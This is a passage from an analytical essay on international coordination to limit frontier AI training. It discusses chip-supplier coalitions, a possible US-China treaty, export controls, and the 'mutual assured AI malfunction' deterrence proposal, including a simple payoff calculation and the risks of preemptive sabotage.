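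The states that supply AI hardware could form a much more powerful club. If the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan refused to supply any country that rejected a limit on training, even the United States would struggle to replace what they sell. They are very unlikely to try, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American military support and ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate. Chips already in data centres would also keep working. These states are more likely to help enforce a limit that the United States supports than to force one on it.

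An agreement between the United States and China, which others could join later, would change the incentives of the two states that matter most. Barrett's model suggests that two countries can sustain such a treaty. They could then pressure third countries, the United States by restricting chips and both by limiting access to their markets. Few of those countries could carry out a frontier AI project without American or Chinese technology.

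However, the United States now uses chip restrictions against China itself. It announced the latest ones on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, and China threatened countermeasures. China might find it attractive to have the restrictions relaxed in return for inspections and a limit on training. But extra chips would be most useful to China if it later broke the agreement, so the United States would probably want the inspections to work before it delivered many chips.

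Deterrence can restrain a state without its consent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI, and that fear of sabotage can hold all sides back. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. The sabotage could escalate from spying and covert interference in training to cyberattacks on power supplies or data centres, and then to physical attacks. They want states to make these steps clear in advance and to put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

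A credible threat of sabotage would change an outsider's choice. Against a Careful rival, a state gets 4 points for going Fast and 3 for going Careful. If sabotage would leave a Fast state with nothing, Careful is the better choice when the chance of sabotage is above 25 percent. The main advantage of this threat over the other alternatives is that a state can make it without a treaty or a common market.

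But the threatening state must find the project in time and judge that it is dangerous. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a visible attack, while this strategy requires a state to act before any harm occurs, on evidence that may be wrong. It also gives states a reason to hide or fortify their data centres, which would make verification harder. An attack that destroyed chips might miss copies of the model elsewhere, and an attack on American or Chinese territory could start a war between nuclear powers. The halt agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow similar attacks, but it would first set a limit its members had accepted. Without such a limit, each side would have to guess which training run might provoke the other.
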